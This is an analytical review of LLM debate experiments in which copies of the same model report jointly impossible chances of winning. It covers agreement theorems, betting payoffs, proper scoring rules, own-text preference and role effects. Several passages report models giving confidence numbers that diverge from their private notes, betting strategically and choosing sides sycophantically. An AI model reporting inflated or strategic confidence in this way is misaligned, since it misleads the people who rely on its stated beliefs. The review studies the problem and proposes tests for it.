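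Another test compares how much beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that for a rational agent the two must be equal on average, whatever the source of the evidence. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief *b* is *b*(1 − *b*), which is largest at 50 percent. In the one-speech example, the move from 50 to 75 or 25 percent counts as 0.25², or 0.0625, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875. If a debater went from 73 to 78 to 83 percent in every debate, its movement would be only 0.005, but its uncertainty would fall by 0.056, about eleven times as much. A rational forecaster can't become steadily surer in small steps every time, and must sometimes have sizable setbacks on the way to certainty.

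### Can two copies agree to disagree?

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two rational people have the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have quite different information. Suppose both debaters report a 75 percent chance of winning. The Proposition then gives a Proposition win a probability of 75 percent, while the Opposition gives it 25 percent. Under the theorem's conditions these probabilities would have to be equal, so the two reports would have to add up to 100.

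Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Debaters could do the same if their bets were public. In the one-speech example, two debaters that both announce 75 would each learn that the other's speech is strong, and both should drop to 50.

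The theorem rests on several premises, and the experiment satisfies them to different degrees.

**Rational updating** requires each person's probability to follow from the prior and the evidence by the rules of probability. The debaters' reported probabilities rose on average, which is a reason to doubt that they updated this way, unless their expectations were wrong.

Two copies of one model come about as close to having a common prior as any two agents can. *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) describes experts with a shared worldview as people who would reach exactly the same conclusions if each knew what the other knows. Copies should meet that description, because they are the same program. The only obstacle is the instruction to defend one side. It identifies which speeches are a copy's own, but it is not evidence that those speeches are better. If the instruction changes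 how a copy judges the speeches, the two copies no longer share a worldview.

People often reject the assumption that they share a common prior, because they seem to start from different outlooks. *The Complexity of Agreement* replies that nobody has good grounds to favour their own prior, since it might have been switched with someone else's at birth. The experimenters could actually have made such a switch with the copies, by sending each one the other's instructions. A common prior is much more doubtful in debates between different models, because their training differs. The limits on calibrated reports still apply to those models, because they don't depend on a common prior.

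Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree without either making a mistake, if those probabilities are not **common knowledge**. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states of the world, in which the event happens in states 1 and 4. Call the two people Ann and Ben. Ann can tell only whether the state is in the first pair or the second, and Ben can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ann says 1/2 and Ben says 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But Ben can't rule out state 3, where Ann would not know whether he says 1/3 or 1, so Ben's probability is not common knowledge.

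This premise of the theorem may nearly hold even with private bets, where the copies never see each other's numbers, because a copy can sometimes predict its twin's number. In the plain self-debates, GPT-4o mini's twelve closing reports averaged 80, with a standard deviation of only about 4 points. If a copy knew that it says roughly 80 whatever it has just written, it would know that its twin was about to say roughly 80, and that the twin could work out the same about it. That is close to common knowledge. Reports that hardly vary also undermine the defence from private information, which only works if a debater reports a different number after a weak speech.

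In a note that Prasad and Nguyen print, an Opposition debater predicts that its opponent, a copy of the same model, will reason the same way and also bet high. The debater treats this as a reason to bet the maximum, which raises the question of whether a bet is a probability.

Public bets bring the copies closer to meeting the theorem's premise, but they still don't fully meet it. Each copy can see its opponent's bets from earlier rounds, but the closing bets come after new speeches that the other side hasn't read. Two high closing bets therefore don't directly contradict the theorem. However, *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that when common knowledge is only approximate, the gap between two people's probabilities still has an upper limit, which depends on how good the approximation is. Whatever the copies learned from their latest speeches,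 most had already seen their opponent claim to be the likely winner, which should have brought their bets down towards a total of 100. The averages were almost the same as with private bets.

Aumann notes that telling each other their numbers creates common knowledge only if two people trust each other. A debater might dismiss its opponent's 75 as a bluff or a product of bias. Aumann suggests that even people who respect each other may disagree because each suspects the other of systematic errors. If the debaters are copies of the same model, a copy that thinks the other's 75 is inflated has just as much reason to think its own number is inflated.

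## Do the reported numbers show what the models believe?

The limits on calibrated reports apply only if the numbers are probabilities. The Opposition debater that bet the maximum because its twin would bet high doesn't seem to have been forecasting the verdict. Prasad and Nguyen treat each number as a debater's estimate of its chance of winning. But they also call it a bet, refer to "dollar amounts" in one of their instructions, and include rules in their appendix under which debaters win and lose tokens. The size of a bet depends on the payoff as well as the probability of winning, so someone who gives a horse a 60 percent chance may sensibly bet nothing on it or everything they have.

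### What the token rules reward

Under the rules in the appendix, the winner receives both bets and the loser forfeits its own. This wording can describe two different payouts. Suppose a debater with a 60 percent chance of winning bets *b* tokens against its rival's *r*.

Suppose first that the winner gains an amount equal to its own bet, on top of the rival's. The debater's expected gain is then

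0.6(*b* + *r*) − 0.4*b* = 0.2*b* + 0.6*r*.

Every extra token it stakes earns 0.2 tokens on average, so its best bet is 100.

Now suppose that the winner merely gets its stake back and takes the rival's, as in an ordinary pot. The expected gain becomes

0.6*r* − 0.4*b*.

Each extra token a debater bets now loses it 0.4 tokens on average and earns nothing, so its best bet is 0. A debater that bets nothing can still collect its rival's bet, a problem card games avoid by making players match each other's stakes.

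Neither payout makes 60 the best bet. If winners gain the amount they bet, every debater with a chance above 50 percent should bet 100 and every debater below 50 should bet 0, so a bet shows only which side the debater thinks is more likely to win. If winners only get their stake back, every debater who is less than certain of winning should bet 0, so the bets show almost nothing about what the debaters believe.

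Both calculations treat the rival's bet as fixed. A copy debating its twin might reason that whatever it bets, the twin will bet too. Setting *r* equal to *b* changes the returned-stake result from −0.4 tokens per token staked to +0.2, so the best bet rises from 0 to 100. If winners gain their own bet as well, the maximum is the best bet for any copy with more than a one in three chance of winning. The Opposition debater's decision to bet everything could therefore be reasonable under such rules, and it would not show whether the debater expected to win. But a debater that predicts a high bet from its twin has no added reason to bet high unless it thinks the two choices are linked. Otherwise, the twin's bet adds the same amount to its expected gain whatever it stakes.

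The debaters may not have seen these rules. The paper includes them only in the instructions to a model that later evaluated the debaters' private notes, not in the debaters' prompts. But one of the debater prompts printed in the paper is probably the wrong one, so the code that ran the debates would be better evidence.

Most debaters don't seem to have been trying to maximise tokens, since either payout would have pushed them to report 0 or 100 whenever they thought they had an edge. GPT-4o mini's closing reports in the plain self-debates stayed close to 80. When told that its chance was exactly 50 percent, o3-mini answered 50 every time. These reports look like answers to a question about probability. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose bets were widely scattered, may be an exception.

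### What a proper scoring rule would reward

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), which traces the idea to work by McCarthy in 1956, calls such a rule strict if every other report gives a worse expected score, whatever probability the forecaster believes.

The quadratic rule is a simple example. It pays 100 tokens minus a penalty that grows with the square of the miss. A debater that reports *q* loses (100 − *q*)²/100 tokens if it wins the debate and *q*²/100 if it loses. For a debater with a 60 percent chance, the expected payment works out as

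76 − (*q* − 60)²/100,

which is highest at *q* = 60. The table compares this with the token rules, assuming that the rival bets 70.

| Number given | Winner gains its own bet and the rival's | Winner gets its stake back and takes the rival's | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| 60 | 54 | 18 | 76 |
| 100 | 62 | 2 | 60 |

The quadratic rule works like a shop that sells tickets at every price from 0 to 1, each worth one token if the debater wins. A debater with a 60 percent chance of winning should buy every ticket that costs less than 0.60 and none that costs more. Reporting 75 means buying every ticket up to 0.75, including some at 0.70 that are worth only 0.60 on average. The profit from these purchases equals the score under the quadratic rule, apart from a constant and a change of scale. Under the token rules in the appendix, a debater is offered only one bet at one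 price, so its choice can't reveal the price at which it would stop buying.

The quadratic rule penalizes moderate exaggeration only lightly. Reporting 75 instead of 60 lowers a debater's payoff by only 2.25 tokens on average, so a debater with even a slight preference for sounding confident might accept the loss. The logarithmic rule, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives as the most familiar proper rule, is harsher at the extremes. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a debater that reports 100 and loses the debate receives an infinite penalty.

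Tokens may not matter to a language model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments with people can assume that participants prefer more money to less. Nobody can safely assume this of a model, and a promise of payment in a simulation may not be credible to it. A scoring rule in a prompt may therefore only make clear that the experimenter wants a probability, but in training, a developer can use the score to change the model itself.

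Newer models can at least give good probabilities under a stated rule when they have no side to defend. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a set of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome, and a new case to judge. They built the data so that they knew the correct probability, then asked the models for it under a quadratic scoring rule and, in separate prompts, for decisions at nine trade-offs between the two kinds of error. On problems with no features or one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no mistake that led to a loss at any of the nine trade-offs, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. On harder problems, these models' losses came mainly from wrong probabilities, not from decisions that contradicted them. However,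 every request for a probability included the scoring rule, so the results don't show whether the rule improved the answers.

### Do the private notes contradict the bets?

If debaters often bet strategically, their private notes should sometimes show it. For example, a debater might write that the contest was close and then bet 90. Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each bet matched the debater's note, was too high for it (overbetting) or was too low (underbetting). They included only bets above 10.

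In the debates between different models, Gemini classed only 3.1 percent of the bets as overbetting. Prasad and Nguyen treat mismatches between notes and bets as a warning that models' written reasoning may not be faithful. These debates also produced the highest reports of the four versions, with an average excess of 28 points over the three rounds. Strategic betting of a kind that shows in the notes explains very little of that excess, though Prasad and Nguyen don't make this point. If 3.1 percent of the bets were too high by 30 points each, they would add about one point to the average. Even if every one of those bets were 100 and the private estimate behind it 0, they would add only about three.

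Two other facts make bluffing an unlikely explanation. The opponent couldn't see the bets in three of the four versions, and the bets hardly changed when they were public.

Gemini had limitations as an evaluator. It was one of the ten debaters, so it assessed some of its own notes, and its own bets had been the most erratic. It also worked from the token rules, which the debaters may never have received. Finally, it had to compare written notes with numerical bets, and a note that describes a strong position with a few weaknesses would fit a bet of 65 about as well as one of 85. The comparison could therefore easily miss an exaggeration of 15 points, which is roughly how much too high the opening bets were in the plain self-debates.

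A larger problem is that the same model produces both the note and the bet, under the same instruction to defend a side. When the two agree, the note may describe the judgement that produced the bet, but the model may also have written both as an advocate, or written the note to fit the bet. Agreement therefore can't show that the note describes how the model arrived at the bet. Disagreement is more informative. If a debater writes "about even" and bets 90, the two can't both be its forecast, though it would take further evidence to show which, if either, the model would act on.

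### Belief, role or habit

A model that reports high confidence might believe it is likely to win, in the sense that it would also rely on that estimate when making choices. It might instead be playing a role, like a barrister who tells reporters that the case is going well. Or it might be giving a number that it tends to produce whenever someone asks for its confidence.

There is some evidence that the reported numbers are habitual. When models debated other models, the ten opening averages all lay between 65 and 80 percent, although a strong debater and a weak one should give quite different forecasts. Prasad and Nguyen describe a level of about 73 percent as an "attractor state". Claude 3.5 Haiku opened at 71.7 against other models, 71.3 against a copy of itself and 73.3 when the bets were public, as if the opponent made no difference. The habitual number is not the same for all models,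 though. The two models in *CRAwDAD* seemed to avoid stating any confidence between 65 and 80 percent, the range that contained most of the debaters' opening averages.

Habit can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's chat model reported 74.6 against other models but 54.6 against a copy of itself, and nearly all the models' numbers rose during the debates. The drop to around 50 in the debates where models were told the odds is harder to interpret, because a model that has just read "50 percent" may repeat it.

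*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* indirectly supports the role explanation. In that study, three models answered questions as different characters, such as an expert, a layman, or people of different ages, genders and races, and their stated confidence followed stereotypes about those characters. A debater's instructions also give it a character, someone trying to win. But the study's questions involved no opponent or assigned side, so it shows only that a role can change stated confidence, not how much of the debaters' overconfidence comes from their role.

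Several tests could tell these explanations apart. Suppose a debater has reported 75:

| Test | If 75 is a belief | If it is part of the role | If it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a separate conversation how likely the *opponent* is to win | About 25 | About 25 | About 75 |
| Release the debater from its side and ask for its honest forecast | About 75 | Lower | About 75 |
| Offer choices between a sure payment and a prize for winning | It switches near 75 | It switches at a lower price | The switch has no fixed relation to 75 |
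| Read the probabilities the model gives to each possible number | They change with the quality of the speeches | They change with the instructions about its role | They favour the same number whatever the speeches |

Asking each debater for its opponent's chance of winning seems the best place to start, because it takes little effort. A debater that gives both itself and its opponent a 75 percent chance has not made a forecast, since the two chances can't total more than 100 percent. But the question can't show whether a model believes its answer or is playing its role, because an advocate would also give its opponent a low chance.

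Releasing a debater from its assigned side addresses that problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* asked models which position they would prefer to defend, but the answers concern the motion, not the chance of winning after three speeches.

A fresh copy of the model, reading the transcript with no side to defend, would also have no role to play. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* comes close to this test with ordinary questions. It obtained confidence estimates from Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview without letting the models remember their first answers, and found a marked bias towards choices the models had already made. If a fresh copy reported 50 where the debater reported 75, the difference would have to come from the debater's situation. But this wouldn't prove that the debater was only playing a role,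 because defending a side, or a preference for its own text, may have changed what it believed.

A model's choices are probably the best way to separate its beliefs from its assigned role. Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision, so that it can't make the second answer fit the first. They test whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises, and whether adding the decision to the stated probability improves a prediction of the outcome. If adding the decision helps, the model has information that its stated probability leaves out. In their medical diagnosis tasks, the stated probabilities left out some of the information in the decisions, but only a little for the strongest models.

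*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a simpler choice. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). A debate experiment could use the same scoring and let each side withdraw before the verdict. If losing took away 4 points, a debater should stay in only if its chance of winning was above 80 percent. If a debater withdrew just after reporting 90, that would be good evidence that it didn't believe its number.

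A model may also choose badly because it lacks skill. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability it needed and asked it only to pick the best action. Without reasoning, its choice agreed with the probability only 87 to 90 percent of the time. A debater that reports a 75 percent chance of winning and turns down a good bet may therefore be insincere or just bad at betting, so the experimenter should first check that it bets well when it has no side to argue. A debater might also stay in character and bet on itself even if it doesn't expect to win.

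The model's internal probabilities offer a different kind of evidence. Before it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of the words in a speech to diagnose multi-agent debates, but these can't be used to forecast the verdict, because a fluent speech can still lose. The probabilities for the number the model reports are more useful. If a debater assigned most of the probability to 75 after a poor speech as well as after a good one, that would suggest it reports 75 out of habit.

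Even if a reported number comes from an internal assessment, it may be a poor guide to the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) asks whether stated confidence comes straight from the token probabilities or from a richer evaluation of the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews evidence for the richer evaluation, in which the model computes its confidence while writing the answer, stores it and retrieves it when asked. But it also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signal for how confident a model will sound is separate from the one that tracks whether it is right. If debaters work in the same way, a report of 75 could accurately express an internal signal and still have little to do with the model's chance of winning.

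None of the experiments on models' choices or internal signals used debaters with assigned sides, so the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The right explanation may also differ between models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's opening number looks more like a habit than the DeepSeek chat model's does.

### Winning in front of an unnamed judge

Prasad and Nguyen's instructions to the debaters didn't identify the judge, so a debater could have been predicting the verdict of a panel of AI models, a human audience or an ideal judge who always rewards the better argument. These would give different forecasts. The actual jury sided with the Opposition in 71.7 percent of debates, and a debater told this should have reported about 72 for the Opposition and 28 for the Proposition.

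The vague question could justify two reports that add up to 150 if each copy imagined a judge who suited its own side. The Proposition might picture a policy expert who likes detailed schemes, and the Opposition might picture a sceptical voter. Each could then be right about its imaginary judge, and the two reports would be forecasts of different events. The vagueness doesn't justify the total by itself, because two copies with the same uncertainty about the judge should still give reports that add up to about 100 on average.

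A rerun could remove this ambiguity by naming the judge and showing both debaters some of its earlier verdicts. This would be essential if the rerun used a proper scoring rule, which rewards the best forecast of what the judge will decide, even if the judge is biased towards one side.

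## How much of the excess comes from being assigned a side?

In the plain self-debates, the two copies' opening reports added up to 128 on average. The instruction to defend one side is the obvious explanation for the extra 28 points, since it is what differs between the two copies. But three other causes could push both reports above 50 even if the assigned side had no effect on the model's judgement. A debater has already written a speech before its first report, and it may rate that speech highly just because it wrote it. It may also give high numbers whenever someone asks for its confidence, or underestimate its opponent.

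The *side-assignment effect* is the change in a debater's judgement caused by assigning it one side rather than the other. To measure it, experimenters must change only the side.

### A test that isolates the side

The experimenters could show three fresh copies of one model the transcript of a finished debate between two other models. They would tell one copy that it represents the Proposition and another that it represents the Opposition, and give the third no side. None of the copies would have written any of the speeches, and all three would have read the same ones, so private information couldn't explain a disagreement.

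The neutral copy should forecast each side's chance in a separate conversation. If the experimenters asked it only about the Proposition, they would miss a general tendency to give high numbers to whatever outcome a question names. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that the Proposition's and the Opposition's copies give themselves, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the chances that the neutral copy gives those two sides. Then

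*a* + *b* − 100 = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 100) + (*a* − *n*₁) + (*b* − *n*₂).

Suppose the neutral copy gives the Proposition a 55% chance of winning and the Opposition 57%, while the copies assigned to those sides give themselves 70% and 72%. The assigned copies' estimates add up to 142%, which is 42 points above 100%. General overconfidence accounts for 12 of those points, and being assigned a side accounts for the other 30, 15 on each side.

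To find out what a model's own text adds, the experimenters could let a copy write the Proposition's speeches and then move it to the Opposition before asking for a forecast. In an evenly matched debate, the possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the excess | Wrote for the Proposition and stays there | Wrote for the Proposition, then moves to the Opposition | Wrote nothing, represents the Proposition | Wrote nothing, has no side |
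|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned side | Favours the Proposition | Favours the Opposition | Favours the Proposition | Favours neither |
| Own text | Favours the Proposition | Favours the Proposition | Favours neither | Favours neither |
| General overconfidence | Favours whichever side the question names | Same | Same | Same |

In Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, every debater had written for its side and still represented it when it gave its report. No debater switched sides and there was no neutral reader, so the excess combines the effects of all these causes with the effect of the debater's opinion of its rival.

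### What the opening averages can separate

The average confidence in winning that models reported at the start fell from 72.9 in debates between different models to 64.1 when they were told their opponent was their equal, and to 50.0 when they were also told the odds.

The first drop, of 8.8 points, seems to be the part of the excess that came from a low opinion of the rival. But nearly half of the total drop came from two models, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose confidence fell by 20 points or more. The confidence of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, so a low opinion of the rival explains almost none of their overconfidence.

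In another run, Prasad and Nguyen told each debater that its opponent was highly skilled, although the opponent was again a copy of itself. The debaters' opening confidence averaged 63.9, almost the same as when they were told the opponent was their equal. A debater should give itself a lower chance against an expert than against an equal, unless it considers itself an expert, so the result casts doubt on whether debaters assess their opponents at all. Perhaps any mention of a capable opponent lowers their confidence to the mid-60s.

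The debaters who were told the odds still had a side and had written a speech for it, so neither having a side nor writing for it forces a model to report a high chance of winning. But these debaters may only have repeated the figure they were given, so stating the odds may hide the effect of the side without removing it.

If the debaters believed what they were told about their rival, the remaining excess of about 14 points per debater comes from being assigned a side, the debater's own text and general overconfidence combined.

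### Own-text preference

*Own-text preference* is a model's tendency to be more confident in a text because the model wrote it, whichever side the text supports. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide the best evidence for it in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They placed an answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

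The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average gap was 18.1 points when they stated a percentage and 26.8 points when they chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". It was 15.8 points when the experimenters measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the word "true". The gap in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35.4 for the larger Qwen model. For GPT-5.2, a newer proprietary model, the gap was 11.2 points.

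The experimenters tried all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers they presented as the model's own were wrong, and many were answers it would never have chosen. The extra confidence therefore can't come from good reasons the model had while answering, and labeling an answer as the model's own was enough to produce it. The effect was partly due to wording, since the question about the model's own answer asked about "your answer" and the other asked about "the answer".

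Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found general overconfidence, the kind that would show up even in a neutral reader. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. When the options appeared as the user's, the totals averaged between about 135 and 243 percent, depending on how the experimenters measured confidence. When the options appeared as the model's own, they averaged between about 198 and 315 percent. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, and more so when the answers seemed to be their own.

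These effects are large enough to explain the debaters' opening confidence in the plain self-debates, even if being assigned a side had no effect. That confidence was 14.1 points too high, and each debater reported it right after writing its own speech. Gemma 3 27B, which was in both studies, was 32.1 points more confident in answers presented as its own, and its opening confidence in the self-debates was 18.8 points above 50.

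But the two kinds of number aren't directly comparable. A model can have high confidence that its speech is right and still account for the fact that a copy of itself is writing an equally good one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested only questions with correct answers, and left open whether the preference extends to more subjective tasks.

A model can also stick to an answer that nobody told it to defend. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer, often after advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, but only 13.1 percent of the time when they left it visible. It never changed its answer when that answer was visible and it received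 no advice.

### When the side matches the model's own view

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* found that models have an advantage when they argue for what they believe. The researchers asked four models 300 opinion questions, five times each, and then asked them again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model held a consistent view. The models then debated both positions on each question in front of a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

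The judge may be partly responsible for the advantage. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 84.5 percent of the time, whichever models were debating. If the judge favored the same positions as the debaters, those positions would tend to win even if the debaters argued no better for them. The researchers didn't measure which positions the judge favored independently of the debates.

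The study recorded which side won but not whether each debater expected to win. A rerun would only need to ask the debaters for win reports. If the reports followed belief, they would be above 50 for the favoured side and below 50 for the other, but if they followed the assigned side, they would be high for both.

Another of its findings suggests how a debater on the unfavoured side might become overconfident. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it usually rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If debaters would rate the speeches as GPT-5-chat did, a debater that judged its chances by the quality of its speech might be more confident on the side where it loses more often.

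When the models were free to choose a side and were given a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, they often chose the judge's view over their own. Without such a description, they rarely chose a side they disagreed with. This may only have been sycophancy, but it suggests that a model can predict to some extent which side will win before it has a side to defend.

### Does arguing for a position change a model's opinion?

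If defending a side changes what a model thinks of the motion, the change might last after the model is free to give its own view. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Control conversations contained an essay on an unrelated topic in statistics. The researchers then told GPT-4o to set the essay aside and rate Putin on four questions according to its true perceptions.

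GPT-4o gave higher ratings after writing a favourable essay than after writing an unfavourable one. In a second study of 900 conversations, the researchers sometimes told it that it could choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful. In other conversations they ordered a particular essay, which is closer to what happens to a debater. When they ordered the essay, the favourable and unfavourable groups' ratings still differed by 1.76 standard deviations, about three quarters of the 2.32 difference when GPT-4o was told it could choose.

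Psychologists have found a similar change in people, but usually only when they feel they chose the position. Lehr and colleagues therefore suspect that much of GPT-4o's shift has a simpler cause, which they call a context window effect. A language model continues the text in front of it, so a favourable rating of Putin is more likely after a glowing essay about him. This effect can't easily explain why the illusion of choice made the shift larger, and differences in essay quality didn't explain it either.

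None of these conditions presented the essays to GPT-4o as someone else's work, so its ratings might have moved because it wrote an essay, because it had a position to defend, or just because the essay was in its context.

Models don't always change their opinion in this way. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) simulated people with language-model agents and gave the agents decision rules based on three psychological theories of attitude change. A minimal agent without such rules showed no attitude change in any condition.

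Facing an opponent can even move a model away from the view it argues for. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or about how to answer a risky request, and had each try to persuade the other. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models moved 13 to 29 points on average from where they started. Some of this movement may be noise, since a model doesn't always answer a hard dilemma the same way.

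These models were defending their own first answers rather than an assigned side, and they were free to concede. Their shift towards the opponent's view makes it less likely that arguing for a position is enough to entrench it. The shift doesn't contradict the rising win reports, which are forecasts of the verdict, not opinions on the motion.

A model's internal activity can also change with the part it plays. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the activity inside Gemma 3 27B. They then gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma played each part in turn, the answers about consciousness that the classifier labeled true switched back and forth.

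The classifier was built to keep working when a user tells the model to answer every question with its opposite, so such a reversal doesn't fully explain the switching. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the switching as role-playing rather than a change in what the model knows. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part.

This result is the best sign that a role affects more than the wording of a model's replies. If a debater's internal assessment of the arguments shifts in the same way, the high chance of winning it reports might match that assessment and still depend entirely on its assigned side. But the script presented Gemma's lines as its own words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of appearing to have written those lines. The experiment also concerned facts about the model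 rather than its chance of winning a debate.

### Is this motivated reasoning?

Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at accuracy from motivated reasoning, which aims at a conclusion the person already wants to reach. Motivated reasoning seems to describe the debaters well. Two copies of the same model read the same opening speeches, and each concludes that they favour the side it was told to defend. Lehr and colleagues also found a larger shift after a free choice, which suggests something beyond obedience, since a model that only followed instructions should have shifted at least as much after an order.

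A simpler explanation, however, is that a model told to win a debate writes like an advocate, and advocates usually predict that they will win. The model has seen many examples of this in training. It could produce a win report of 75 by following its instructions or imitating advocates, without weighing any argument unfairly.

Two other studies give little support to the idea that models are generally prone to motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models and found that the models, without an assigned persona, did not reproduce the human pattern. But these models had no side to defend, so they may have had no conclusion to reason towards. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the debates because it gave a model a stake in the outcome. The model answered the same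 problem of dividing goods several times, each time in the role of a different recipient. Some answers favoured its own role, but others sacrificed its share for someone else's benefit, so having a stake did not reliably make it self-serving, although nobody had told it to win.

To test whether a debater's high number comes from advocacy or motivated reasoning, experimenters could ask it to score the strength of each argument in the transcript. They could then compare its scores with those of a neutral copy that had read the same speeches but never had a side. If the debater scored its rival's arguments about as high as the neutral copy did and still reported 80, the number would be advocacy. If it scored them lower, its judgement might be biased, or it might be arguing for its side through the scores too. The experimenters could then release it from its side and ask for the scores again.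 If they stayed below the neutral copy's, that would favour motivated reasoning.

At present, "motivated reasoning" is a reasonable name for the pattern in the reports, but no experiment has shown that it is the cause.

### How much is left for the side itself?

Debaters facing other models were overconfident by 22.9 points in their opening reports. Being assigned a side could account for anywhere from zero to about 14 of those points, since the debaters' preference for their own text and general overconfidence could together explain all 14. The upper limit assumes that telling debaters their rival is an equal only corrects their opinion of that rival. If it also makes them less partisan, the assigned side could account for more than 14 points.

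For now, models' preference for their own text is the better-supported explanation for most of the excess, because experimenters have measured it directly in several models and found it to be about the right size. The evidence that being assigned a side has a separate effect is less direct. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin and the changes in Gemma's internal activity make such an effect plausible, but neither experiment asked a model who would win.

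Even if the assigned side has no direct effect on a debater's judgement, it still matters because it determines what the debater writes. Two copies of a model free to choose their positions would often choose the same one, and neither would have its own speech to prefer over an opposing one. Assigning sides would then contribute to the mutual overestimation only through the speeches.

Researchers could use Prasad and Nguyen's 240 transcripts to test how much of the excess comes from being assigned a side. Fresh copies of the same models could read the speeches with the assigned sides kept, swapped or removed, so no new debates would be needed.

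## Why do the reports rise as the debate goes on?

When a debater gives its first report, it already has an assigned side, a speech of its own and an opinion of its rival. If these inflated every report by the same amount, reported confidence would start high and stay level. In the plain self-debates it rose by another 11.1 points, so something that changes during the debate must be raising it. Between reports, the instructions ask for a different kind of speech, the debater reads more of its opponent's case, and the transcript comes to contain more of the debater's own words.

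### What the speech instructions ask for

Prasad and Nguyen gave the debaters a template for each speech, and the templates become more one-sided as the debate goes on. In the opening, the debater gives two or three arguments and explains how they prove its side. It can't compare the two cases yet, because it hasn't read its opponent's. In the rebuttal, it attacks three of its opponent's claims, then fills in sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win". In the closing, it explains why its evidence is stronger, what its opponent failed to address and why any lost points don't matter, then gives a "clear reason for voting our side". The debater then reports its chance of winning.

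After a page of reasons why one side has won, a high number is a more natural continuation than a low one. This would be another case of the context window effect that Lehr and colleagues suspected in GPT-4o.

But all ten models received the same templates, and their reports rose by very different amounts:

| Model | Plain self-debate: opening to rebuttal | Plain self-debate: rebuttal to closing | Plain self-debate: total | "Exactly 50 percent": total |
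|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 4.8 | 11.9 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek chat | 5.0 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | −3.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.2 | 7.9 | 17.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 10.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
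| QwQ-32B | 6.8 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 0.0 |

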